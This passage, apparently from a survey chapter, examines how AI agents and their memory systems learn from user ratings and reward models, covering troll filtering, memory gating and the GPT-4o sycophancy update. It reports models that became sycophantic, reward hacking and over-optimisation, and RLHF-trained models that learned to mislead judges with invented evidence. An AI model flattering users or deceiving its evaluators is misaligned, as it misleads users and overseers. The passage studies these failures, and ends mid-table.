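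Reactions in ordinary words are more common, but they are hard to interpret. A user who rephrases a request may be correcting the AI or may have had a new idea. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, collected such reactions from two large sets of real chats. They tested whether a model improves more when it is trained on what the user said, such as a request for clarification, as well as on whether the user was pleased. Adding what the user said helped with short questions written by researchers but not with longer and more complex ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that such comments may still contain information that no automatic check would find.

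Meta has trained a product on its users' reactions for longer than most companies have. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta compared eight of them with an earlier model in week-long tests on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Over the project, the share of cases in which the model broke its character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

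Meta's engineers tried five user signals: whether someone continued the conversation within ten minutes, gave a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or wrote a comment. They found the data noisy even after heavy filtering, so the main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of replies. The engineers used only two of the signals, continuing and thumbs-up. They used models to predict how users would respond, and these predictions served only to help choose which replies entered the training set. They call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

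They also kept popular characters from dominating the training data by allowing no character to supply more than 3% of the selected conversations. At least 10% of the samples had to be first exchanges, because the engineers wanted to improve the model's opening replies. Nie and colleagues don't measure the separate effect of these limits. The results concern engagement, which was Meta's goal, but people can spend more time with a chatbot without being better off.

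### Polite thanks for a failure

Even a reaction that clearly sounds positive can be a bad guide to what a model should learn. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, learn every night from the day's reactions. The models did 30 tasks a day, and simulated users responded in words. A separate program classified each reaction as approval, disapproval or unclear. The models trained each night on the approved attempts, with lukewarm approval counting half. In the shopping tasks, the model tried again after disapproval, and the second attempt could be used for training if the user liked it. The experiments covered 127 "lives", lasting from two weeks to a year of simulated days.

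The classifiers sometimes mistook politeness for approval. An early one classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with more than 90% confidence. Kongsilp built the next one from about 48,000 reactions and set it to approve no more than 3% of the negative ones. It met that target on reactions it hadn't seen, but those came from the same kinds of task as its training data. When Kongsilp left bookings and orders out of the training and then tested on them, it approved 8.1% of the negative reactions. In the shopping simulation, where users often gave up politely, three of the five lives with this classifier collapsed after learning from such failures on the first night.

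A third classifier first checks whether the user gave a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five lives that used it stayed close to a model that learned from the true outcomes. They then slowly got worse, although their lessons were still clean, and by day 60 they were no better than models that judged their own work. Kongsilp attributes the decline to a shortage of lessons, which is a drawback of a strict filter.

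A classifier can't help if the user doesn't know what happened. In another set of tests, simulated customers could see their conversation with a service agent but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had done the task. The classifier interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the lessons came from tasks the agent had failed but customers had thanked it for. A shop could avoid some of this by asking for the rating after the replacement parcel arrives.

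Across 97 of the two-week lives, the larger the share of failures among the lessons, the worse the model tended to be at the end (rank correlation −0.81). This doesn't prove that the failures caused the decline, since a weaker model also fails more often. Larger models may cope better with a few bad lessons, and real users may be less polite than simulated ones.

### People who rate dishonestly

Some people give bad feedback on purpose. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied these "trolls" at Meta, which had just opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, they calculated how much trolls damage a program that learns to recognise offensive messages from users' labels.

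They divided messages with known labels among imaginary users, about ten messages each, and made half of the users trolls. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Lazy trolls often labelled at random. "Gaslight" trolls sent only offensive messages, worded to be hard for a program to recognise, and marked all of them safe.

The simplest defence trains a model on part of the data, uses it to predict the labels in the rest, and removes each message where the user's label differs from the prediction. A second defence counts these mismatches for each user and ignores users with too many. The researchers also combined the two. The table shows the final program's error rate on clean test messages.

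| Training data | Ordinary trolls | Lazy trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Suspicious messages removed | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Suspicious users removed | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Suspicious users and messages removed | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| All troll data removed, using the known answers | 8% | 6% | 5% |

When all users were honest, the error rate was 4%. The combined filter repaired most of the damage from ordinary trolls, though only 54% of what it removed was troll data and the rest was good feedback. Every filter in the table made the results worse against gaslight trolls, perhaps because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of that difficult kind for comparison.

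The researchers then studied real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Paid annotators judged 31% of the users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. On 527 messages from 81 conversations, a method that considered a user's other messages found the bad ones more accurately than one that looked at each message alone. These users hadn't labelled anything, so the test didn't measure how well the method finds dishonest ratings.

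Judging the rater as well as the rating suits a shop with regular customers, but it would miss the most likely kind of abuse. Suppose fifty people falsely claim that their lamps never arrived, receive refunds and each leave five stars. Their ratings look the same as those of honest customers who are glad to have their money back. A filter that looks for disagreement would not catch them, and it might instead remove the one customer who gave a generous agent a low rating for carelessness.

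### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of learning from ratings involved sincere users, not trolls. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

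ChatGPT's models learn from several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI doesn't give the weights of its signals, but invented numbers show how a reasonable signal can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

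$$R_{\text{honest}} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w = 0.8 - 0.3w$$

$$R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.5(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w$$

The flattering reply wins when *w* is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Below that, the honest reply wins and the ratings seem harmless. A small change in *w* can therefore change which behaviour the model learns.

Before OpenAI released the update, automatic tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, though they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

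OpenAI could hardly have detected the sycophancy from the trial, because the trial relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If users like agreeable replies, their ratings will favour a sycophantic model both in training and in the trial that follows. The experts had a different standard, the company's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

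By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours and removed the whole update, including any improvements. In an early assessment of the cause, OpenAI said that the ratings probably amplified the shift and that the memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it didn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

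OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the numbers look good, and to give more weight to expert testers. It also planned a trial phase in which volunteers could give direct feedback. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither statement includes evidence of how well these measures work. Measuring long-term satisfaction would probably expose some bad advice, because people would have time to see its results. It wouldn't help the shop with the lamp, since the customer is likely to be just as satisfied with the refund a year later.

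## Training a reward model to stand in for the reviewer

The customer who got the lamp refund was a poor judge of it because they gained from it. Raters who know the shop's refund policy would judge better, but they can review only a small share of what a busy agent does. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people spent about half an hour each on a study that produced 821 usable judgements. At that pace, a million judgements would take more than 50,000 hours. In *Memory-R1*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical to label every operation on an agent's memory.

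A reward model, trained to predict such judgements, stretches a limited number of them over many more cases.

### From comparisons to a score

Raters usually compare two outputs, because most people find it easier to pick the better one than to give each a mark. The reward model *R* gives every output *y* a number, taking into account the request *q* that it answers. The probability that a person prefers output *a* to output *b* depends on the difference between their scores:

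$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid q) = \sigma\big(R(q,y_a) - R(q,y_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log *P* for the outputs they preferred.

Suppose raters compare two replies about the lamp and prefer the firm one, which cites the courier's record, to the generous one. Before training, the reward model scores the generous reply 1.5 and the firm one 0.5. It therefore gives the raters' choice a probability of σ(−1), or 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the firm reply's score to 1.4 and lowers the generous one's to 0.2, which increases the probability to 77% and reduces the loss to 0.26.

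These adjustments also change the scores of replies that no rater has seen. If the firm reply was also longer in every pair, training on those pairs can't separate a preference for firmness from a preference for length.

This formula depends only on the difference between two replies' scores. If the model added ten points to the score of every reply about lamps and none to replies about chairs, the loss would stay the same. A score learned from pairs therefore has no threshold that separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones.

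### Admitting, weighting and training

To use the score as a gate, a developer has to choose a threshold τ. The gate admits a candidate memory if its score reaches τ, and the developer finds a suitable τ by testing different values on cases with known verdicts.

In *MemGym*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a gate for agents that shorten their own working history to save space. Their reward model, MemRM, estimates the probability that the agent would act the same way after its history is shortened. They trained it on about 18,600 cases labeled safe or harmful, so it produces a probability directly and needs no paired comparisons. The labels came from task results, replays of earlier runs and a language model, without human raters. MemRM returns its estimate in under a second, while a test run of a coding task takes about ten minutes.

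On 3,007 new cases from the same kind of coding work, MemRM ranked a randomly chosen safe cut above a randomly chosen harmful one 98.5% of the time. On cuts made by unfamiliar memory methods, or in web browsing, its ranking was close to chance overall. It did better on a subset that Xu and colleagues selected by a rule fixed in advance. For the unfamiliar methods, this subset was about a quarter of the cases, and MemRM ranked 71% of its pairs of safe and harmful cuts correctly. Even on this subset, its predicted probabilities missed the true share of safe cuts by 85 percentage points on average, compared with one point on familiar work, so a threshold tuned on coding would have been useless. The shop would face the same problem if it tuned a gate on parcel refunds and then began selling subscriptions.

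The score can also decide how much each example counts in training. In the loss for learning from users' ratings, each conversation had a weight that depended on its stars. A developer can replace the stars with the reward model's score, for instance through

$$w_i = e^{R_i/\beta}$$

where β controls how strongly the score matters. With β at 1, the firm reply from the example counts 3.3 times as much as the generous one. With β at 0.3, it counts 55 times as much, and with a very small β the model learns almost entirely from the highest-scoring replies. The developer should compare only replies to the same request, because scores for different requests may not share a scale.

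*Learning What to Remember* (2026) gives each text memory a learned score. It adds up seven weighted factors, including how reliable the source is, and tunes the weights to improve the agent's results on its tasks. Developers can see from the weights which factors matter, and a neural network given the same seven factors did no better.

The most ambitious use is to train the program that manages the memory. In *Memory-R1*, a language model decides whether to add each new piece of information, merge it into an existing entry, delete an entry because of it, or ignore it. In one example, a user mentioned adopting a dog named Buddy and later another named Scout. An untrained manager treated this as a contradiction and replaced Buddy with Scout, while the trained one recorded both dogs. The reward depended only on whether a second model used the resulting memory to answer a question correctly.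 Yan and colleagues trained the manager with only 152 questions and their answers.

*From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey, points out that a reward for correct answers doesn't directly require memories to be faithful, traceable or private. A manager could keep a customer's diagnosis, or a false entry that no question depends on, without losing any reward.

In *All-in-One Memory*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a reward model to judge the steps as well. Their manager searches a long record for evidence, writes a note or skips what it found, and decides when to stop. The reward model receives the whole attempt, the correct answer and the passages that support that answer, and scores every step. The researchers first trained it to reproduce scores from fixed rules, such as whether a search found missing evidence, and then to prefer the scores of a language model that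 reasons about each step.

The manager's total reward is an average of averages:

$$R(\tau) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{c \in A} \bar{r}_c$$

Here τ is the whole attempt, *A* is the set of action types that occurred in it, and *r̄* is the average score for actions of type *c*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. So ten routine searches together count no more than the single decision to stop. On LoCoMo, a test with questions about long conversations, the trained system scored 61.0 for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 58.8 without the second stage of reward-model training and 55.8 for the base model.

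Rules and a language model produced all the scores used to train this reward model. The reward model can be used to train a manager to find evidence, but nobody asked people whether they wanted the notes. A shop could use the same procedure with its own raters' scores for a sample of steps, but this would cost much more.

Language models are also uneven judges of memory. In *MemoryRewardBench*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 2,400 pairs of attempts and asked which attempt in each pair had handled memory better. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, choosing correctly 74.75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one type of task, it was right 91% of the time when the worse attempt had lost important information, but only 48% of the time when the worse attempt contained irrelevant information.

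In another setting, both attempts reached the correct answer, but one had skipped some memory updates. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the better attempt 46% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 45%, no better than guessing. When the memory system also attached descriptive tags to its entries, they picked it 84% and 82% of the time. Newer models may do better in every setting. Still, a judge that overlooks skipped updates whenever the answer is right would reward a memory manager that got the right answer by luck.

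### What people think of answers that use their memories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected its labels from the people whose memories were used. Each participant ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT account to produce a profile of their habits and preferences and a list of recent questions. They could edit the profile, and they added events from the past month. For each question, software retrieved nine memories. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then wrote two answers, one with the memories in its prompt and one without. Participants saw the answers side by side, without being told which was which, and chose the one they would rather receive.

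One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon. The answer with memories suggested noon because the participant's profile described it as their most productive time, but the participant much preferred the answer without memories. Another participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting. The answer without memories included a question about what "them" meant. The participant slightly preferred the answer with memories, which drew on a note about a Spider-Man trilogy.

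The researchers also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use memories.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

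Under the ordinary instruction in the middle row, people's preferences depended on which model wrote the answers. They preferred answers with memory by 48.1% to 36.5% for Claude and by 44.1% to 34.9% for GPT, but preferred answers without it by 59.5% to 30.7% for Gemini. How a model uses a memory seems to matter as much as whether it has one.

A language model had gone through up to 100 questions per person and selected the 15 pairs of answers in which the memories made the most difference. Most everyday answers would presumably differ less, so these figures don't show how often memory helps in daily use. The instructions also told participants that the answers differed in their use of memory, which may have made them look for it.

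People weren't entirely consistent either. When ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. Agreement was 73.9% where the first preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight. The researchers therefore built and tested their reward model on the 291 pairs with a strong preference. Its accuracy on the other 530 judgements, which were slight preferences or ties, is unknown and probably lower.

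To build the model, a language model read examples of people's choices and proposed reasons for them. In one run, this produced twelve features, three of them about memory. Each feature *x* compares the two answers in one respect, and the reward model learns a weight *w* for each:

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j x_j\Big)$$

This is the pairwise formula with the difference between the scores written as a sum of parts that a person can inspect, plus a constant *b*. The result *p* is the probability that the person prefers the answer with memories. The researchers tested the model only on people whose judgements it hadn't learned from.

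| Predictor | Correct on the 291 pairs |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the answer without memories | 55.0% |
| Pretrained reward model, shown the memories | 52.9% |
| Pretrained reward model, not shown the memories | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge, given written criteria | 59.6% |
| New model, memory features only | 62.5% |
| New model, other features only | 67.0% |
| New model, all features | 72.8% |

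The existing evaluators chose answers with memories too often. People chose the answer with memories in 45.0% of these pairs, while GPT-5.2 chose it in 67.2% and the pretrained reward model, when it could see the memories, in 81.1%. Like the language-model judge that Xiong and colleagues used for their agents, these evaluators would have accepted much that people didn't want.

The new model's lead is real but smaller than the table suggests. The study's figures for each answering model imply that choosing the answer without memories when Gemini wrote it, and the one with memories otherwise, would have scored 64%. That rule relies on hindsight and ignores the answers' content, but it beats every existing evaluator in the table. The new model beat it for each of the three answering models, by 4 to 14 points.

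There is also more room for improvement than the study implies. It describes 72.8% as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people agree with themselves, but that rate is affected by chance in both of a person's judgements, while a prediction has to match only one. If each judgement reflects the person's settled preference with probability *q*, and errors are independent, two judgements agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Setting this to 0.739 gives a *q* of about 0.85, so a predictor that always gave people's settled preferences would match their judgements about 85% of the time. This estimate is rough because it relies on 46 repeated comparisons and ignores ties.

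The model was right 88.8% of the time in the quarter of cases where it was most confident, so a developer could let it decide those cases and ask people about the rest.

The reward model could help an assistant decide when to leave its memories out of the prompt, but not whether to store them. The note about productive hours made one answer worse but might improve another, so the participant's choice is no reason to delete it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also warns against treating a predicted preference as consent to keep personal information.

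*AdaMem* (2026) uses people's feedback more directly, to rewrite a plain-language rule about what to store for a particular task, topic or person. One program revises the rule and another applies it to later conversations. If the agent stores the wrong things, developers can find out whether it learned a bad rule or failed to follow a good one, which is hard to do with a single score.

### Checks that use no human labels

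Some gates avoid the cost of human labels by testing a memory in another way. *ConsistencyGate* asks a language model how well the source supports a proposed fact, on a scale from 0 to 1. It asks *K* times and stores the fact if the average reaches a threshold:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k \geq \tau$$

The recommended settings are five questions and a threshold of 0.7. If the answers are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, the average is 0.78 and the fact goes into memory.

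The researchers tested the gate on true facts and on copies with one wrong detail, such as a move from Germany instead of Sweden. Without the gate, half of the stored facts were wrong. On short invented texts, the gate reduced this share to 1.2% and kept every true fact. On two collections of longer conversations between people, the share fell only to 34.1% and 36.7%. These percentages imply that the gate let in about 15 of the 50 wrong facts in the first collection and 22 of the 41 in the second. In the first collection, it also rejected 42% of the true facts, often because the conversation had only implied them. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, lowered the shares of wrong facts to 19.0% and 32.1%.

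The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers had already put the true version of each fact in the memory that the gate consulted.

On the invented texts, with an adjustable threshold, asking ten times instead of once only reduced the share of wrong facts from 6.9% to 5.6%. Repetition averages out random variation in the answers, but it doesn't correct the error when a model rates a false statement as plausible every time.

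Such a gate would help little in the lamp case. It might reject "Quick refunds lead to top ratings" as too general, because the log contains only one refund. But it would accept "The customer received a quick refund and left five stars", which is true and could teach the agent the same habit.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Live-Evo*, test whether a lesson improves results. Their agent forecasts real events, such as the winner of a football match, and learns the outcome later. Its error is the Brier score,

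$$BS = \sum_{k}(\hat{p}_k - y_k)^2$$

where *p̂* is the forecast probability of outcome *k*, and *y* is 1 if it happened and 0 if not. Lower is better. An agent that gave the winning team 60% scores 0.32, and one that gave it 80% scores 0.08.

The agent makes every forecast twice, with and without its stored lessons, and adds the reduction in error to the weight of the lessons it used. In the football example, lessons that improved the forecast from 60% to 80% would gain 0.24, and lessons that made it worse would lose weight. The weights affect how readily a search finds a lesson but don't change the model. For the worst 30% of its forecasts, the agent also writes a new lesson and repeats the task with it. It stores the lesson only if the error falls by at least 0.05.

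Over ten weeks and 500 forecasts, the method improved the Brier score of GPT-4.1-mini by 20.8%. It improved the scores of three other models by 3.0% to 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weaker models have more room to improve and make more mistakes to learn from.

The rerun is a weaker test than it appears. Forecasts that went unusually badly tend to go better the second time even without a new lesson, because part of the first failure was bad luck. A lesson written after the match may also contain clues about who won. And improvement on the task that produced the lesson is little evidence of improvement on other tasks. *UMEM* (2026) addresses the last problem by testing each proposed memory on a group of related questions and averaging the results. It also penalises memories that make previously correct answers wrong.

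These methods also need a measurable result. Forecasts can be checked against what happened, but in the shop the obvious measure is the star rating. Rerunning the lamp case with the lesson about quick refunds would probably earn five stars again, and the gate would store the lesson as proven.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better result

A reward model can be fairly accurate on pairs of ordinary outputs and still be a bad target to optimise. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers distinguish a reward model's accuracy from the performance of a system trained with it. Selecting for high scores finds good outputs, but also ones that the reward model overrates. As selection gets stronger, the overrated outputs increasingly dominate, which researchers call over-optimisation.

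The most influential feature in the memory-aware model is the number of headings in an answer, followed by length. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, one standard deviation more headings raises the predicted chance of winning from 50% to 66%, and three raise it to 87%. Per standard deviation, the penalty for unwarranted assumptions about the user is less than a third the size of the reward for headings. People in the study may well have preferred the longer, better-organised answers. No one has yet trained an assistant on this score, but an assistant trained on it could learn to add headings while still assuming too much about the user.

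Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022. They couldn't ask people for enough judgements, so a large reward model played the part of the people. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimised outputs for the smaller models' scores, and checked what the large one thought of the results. When they generated *n* outputs and picked the one with the highest score, the true gain followed a simple curve:

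$$R_{\text{true}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

The distance *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the model's usual outputs, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is unrelated to the one in the training weights). The gain rises at first, peaks at *d* = α/2β and then falls. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.3 for β, the curve gives these results:

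| Outputs to choose from | True gain |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 |

The score of the chosen output rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

This suggests that the three uses of a reward model carry different risks. A gate that admits the better half of the candidates selects only mildly, and the program that wrote them doesn't learn from the gate's decisions. Weighting selects more strongly as β shrinks. A memory manager trained on the score has the most opportunity to exploit it, because over thousands of attempts it can learn to write whatever kind of note the reward model overrates.

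Later work has found the same pattern with other training methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that over-optimisation can set in before training has gone through the data once, even in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises the evidence on size. Gao and colleagues found that the curves change smoothly with the size of the reward model. The size of the model they optimised made little difference, though they tried only two sizes. In later tests without a separate reward model, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. But in other experiments, more capable agents earned higher rewards and did worse at the real task, so it is unclear whether the problem will shrink as agents improve.

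A mathematical result in the same summary limits what a better reward model can achieve. Suppose an agent can behave in any way, and its reward ranks those behaviours differently from the true goal. Unless the reward or the goal scores all behaviours equally, some change in behaviour will raise the reward while making the true result worse. Developers can make such changes harder to find, but they can't rule them out while the reward is imperfect.

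Developers usually penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, much like the penalty that kept the simulated spacecraft landing. This keeps *d* small but gives up some of the possible gain. Developers can also collect new human judgements on the model's latest outputs and retrain the reward model on them, so that it learns about the tricks the model has discovered. The survey of reward hacking reports that this slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain. Using several reward models together helps where they disagree, but Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that it doesn't eliminate the problem, because the reward models share some errors.

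Developers also need a measure that plays no part in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the finished system with separate human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. The shop could set aside 200 refund requests and have the manager judge the agent's replies to them after every update. If an update raises the reward but lowers the manager's approval, the shop should go back to the earlier version.

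### Wrong answers that convince people

That test works only if the manager can recognise a bad reply. An agent trained on people's approval can learn to exploit their mistakes, even though over-optimisation is usually described as a gap between the reward model and the people it imitates.

Wen and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for training with a reward model built on people's judgements. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long texts, and each computer program it wrote, before and after RLHF. The trained model was no better at the tasks, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

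Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, but it had learned to support wrong answers to the questions with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Some of its faulty programs passed the simple tests that the judges tried, and its code had become harder to read. Both habits can win approval from a reviewer in a hurry. When the GPT-4o update made ChatGPT flatter its users, those users liked the replies, whereas these judges were trying to be accurate and still made mistakes.

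In the shop, a memory manager trained on approvals might learn to write "Confirmed across recent cases: prompt refunds improve satisfaction", because the shop's manager tends to approve drafts that sound as if someone has checked them. A more accurate reward model would make this worse, since it would predict the manager's mistakes more precisely. The manager would also repeat those mistakes in any new judgements made with the same information.

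Giving the people who supply the labels better evidence addresses the cause. Hossain and colleagues found that reviewers approved far fewer unsafe requests when they could see the facts behind them, and a rater who sees the courier's signature is harder to persuade that a refund was right. The shop can also give raters some cases whose correct outcome it already knows, as Wen and colleagues did. If raters approve a larger share of the wrong answers in those cases after training, the agent has become more persuasive, regardless of the reward model's score.

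## The two errors of selection and the price of review

If the shop's manager applies a stricter standard to memories, the agent stores fewer wrong ones (false accepts) but rejects more useful ones (false rejects). The right standard depends on how much harm each error does and how likely a memory is to be useful.

### When a memory is worth keeping

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback*, turn this choice into a calculation. A useful memory brings a gain *b* if the agent keeps it and a cost *c*(miss) if the agent drops it. Keeping a useless memory costs *c*(store), and dropping one costs nothing. If η is the chance that the agent will use the memory later, the average values are

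$$\text{keep: } \eta b - (1-\eta)\,c_{\text{store}} \qquad\qquad \text{drop: } -\eta\, c_{\text{miss}}$$

Keeping is at least as good as dropping when

$$\eta \geq \frac{c_{\text{store}}}{b + c_{\text{store}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

Only the ratios between the three numbers matter, so Ji and colleagues scale them to add up to 1. The rule is then to keep a memory if its chance of later use is at least the storage cost.

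Suppose the gain from using a stored memory is 0.3, the loss from storing one that goes unused is 0.2, and the loss from lacking one that is needed is 0.5. The threshold is then a 20% chance of use, where keeping and dropping the memory are both worth −0.1. At a 50% chance, keeping it is worth 0.05 and dropping it is worth −0.25. With these values, it makes sense to keep many memories that the agent will probably never use.

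Ji and colleagues point out that the storage cost of a useless entry is higher when the store is nearly full. The storage cost of a harmful entry is higher still. The formula also works for correctness, with η as the chance that the memory is right. If the storage cost of a wrong lesson about refunds is 4 and the other two values stay at 0.3 and 0.5, the manager should keep the lesson only if it is at least 83% likely to be right. A memory can be wrong and still count as useful by Ji and colleagues' measure. The agent would use "Quick refunds lead to top ratings" for every refund request, so that lesson would probably count as very useful.

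Different kinds of memory may therefore need different standards. The system in *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) applies different standards when an agent reads its memories back. If the status of a constraint or current preference is uncertain, the system still shows it to the agent as background, but it withholds beliefs and unverified facts that are uncertain.

*Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* reports how its automatic gate performed as the required score rose. The figures imply 100 candidates, 36 of them worth keeping. The last column below shows the advantage over storing nothing, calculated with the example's storage cost of 0.2.

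| Required score | Kept | Useful ones kept | Useful ones lost | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100 | 36 | 0 | 16.0 |
| 0.50 | 93 | 35 | 1 | 16.4 |
| 0.55 | 83 | 34 | 2 | 17.4 |
| 0.60 | 76 | 30 | 6 | 14.8 |
| 0.65 | 57 | 21 | 15 | 9.6 |
| 0.70 | 42 | 16 | 20 | 7.6 |

Requiring a score of 0.55 helps, since it removes 17 memories and loses only two useful ones. Above that, the share of useful memories in the store stays near 40%, so raising the required score discards useful and useless memories at about the same rate. With a storage cost of 0.5, storing nothing would be better than any option in the table, because fewer than half of the stored memories are useful.

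### Outcomes that the gate hides

To apply the rule, someone has to estimate the chance that a memory will be useful. The results of earlier decisions give only partial evidence for this estimate, because no one finds out whether a dropped memory would have helped.

David Helmbold, Nick Littlestone and Philip Long described this problem in 1992 as apple tasting. In the version in *Apple Tasting* (2023), a learner sees apples one at a time, some of them rotten, and tastes or discards each one. The learner doesn't find out whether a discarded apple was rotten. A spam filter has the same problem with the messages it removes. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from hiring, credit and content moderation. In medicine, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, a test can look better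 or worse than it is if only some patients get the definitive examination.

With memory, it can take time to learn whether a fact was worth storing. If the agent hasn't used a stored fact after a month, the fact may be useless, or the agent may not have needed it yet. *Beyond Heuristics* (2025) describes the usefulness of decisions about memory as "often delayed, indirect, and uncertain".

Ji and colleagues measured both problems in computer-generated conversation histories for 20 users, in a shorter and a longer version. They first stored every extracted fact. For each later message, a language model decided whether the answer required memory, searched the store, and checked whether the facts it found would improve the answer. Because every fact was stored, the researchers could see the outcomes for facts a gate would have dropped, which are unavailable when a gate is in use.

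Most facts were never useful. On average, 14.2% of facts were useful at least once in the shorter histories (6.4% to 23.6% across users) and 19.9% in the longer ones (11.3% to 25.6%). Useful facts were first used after an average of 13 sessions in the shorter histories and 30 in the longer ones. By then, the system had extracted roughly 200 and 500 newer facts, respectively, so a small store that drops its oldest entries might already have lost the useful one.

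Users also differed in which facts they needed. The researchers trained a simple program to recognise useful facts from their wording. In the shorter histories, it ranked a useful fact above a useless one 76% of the time when trained on the same user's facts, and 62% of the time when trained on other people's. In the longer histories, the figures were 72% and 67%. A general rule is therefore less accurate than one learned from the user's own facts, but still better than guessing.

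Their gate, Warm-Start UCB, starts with what it has learned from other users and adjusts to the current one. It keeps a fact *x* if

$$\hat{\eta}(x) + \text{bonus}(x) \geq \kappa\,\tau$$

Here η̂ is the estimated chance that the agent will use the fact within a fixed waiting period, and τ is the threshold. Some useful facts are not used until after the waiting period, so the gate multiplies the threshold by κ, the share of useful facts that are used in time. If κ is 0.8, a threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.16. The bonus is larger for facts unlike those the gate has already stored. The gate therefore keeps a fact when the estimate is uncertain, because a dropped fact provides no data to improve later estimates.

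Ji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the gate's total extra loss over the best threshold rule eventually grows with about the square root of the number of facts, so four times as many facts would cause about twice the extra loss. The proof assumes that a user's needs don't change over time. In the experiments, they chose the threshold and the size of the bonus by trial instead of calculating them from costs.

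The table shows, for the longer histories, the percentage of times a useful fact was still in the store when the agent needed it.

| Gate | Room for 120 facts | Room for 500 | Room for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, drop the oldest | 20.2 | 50.8 | 73.8 |
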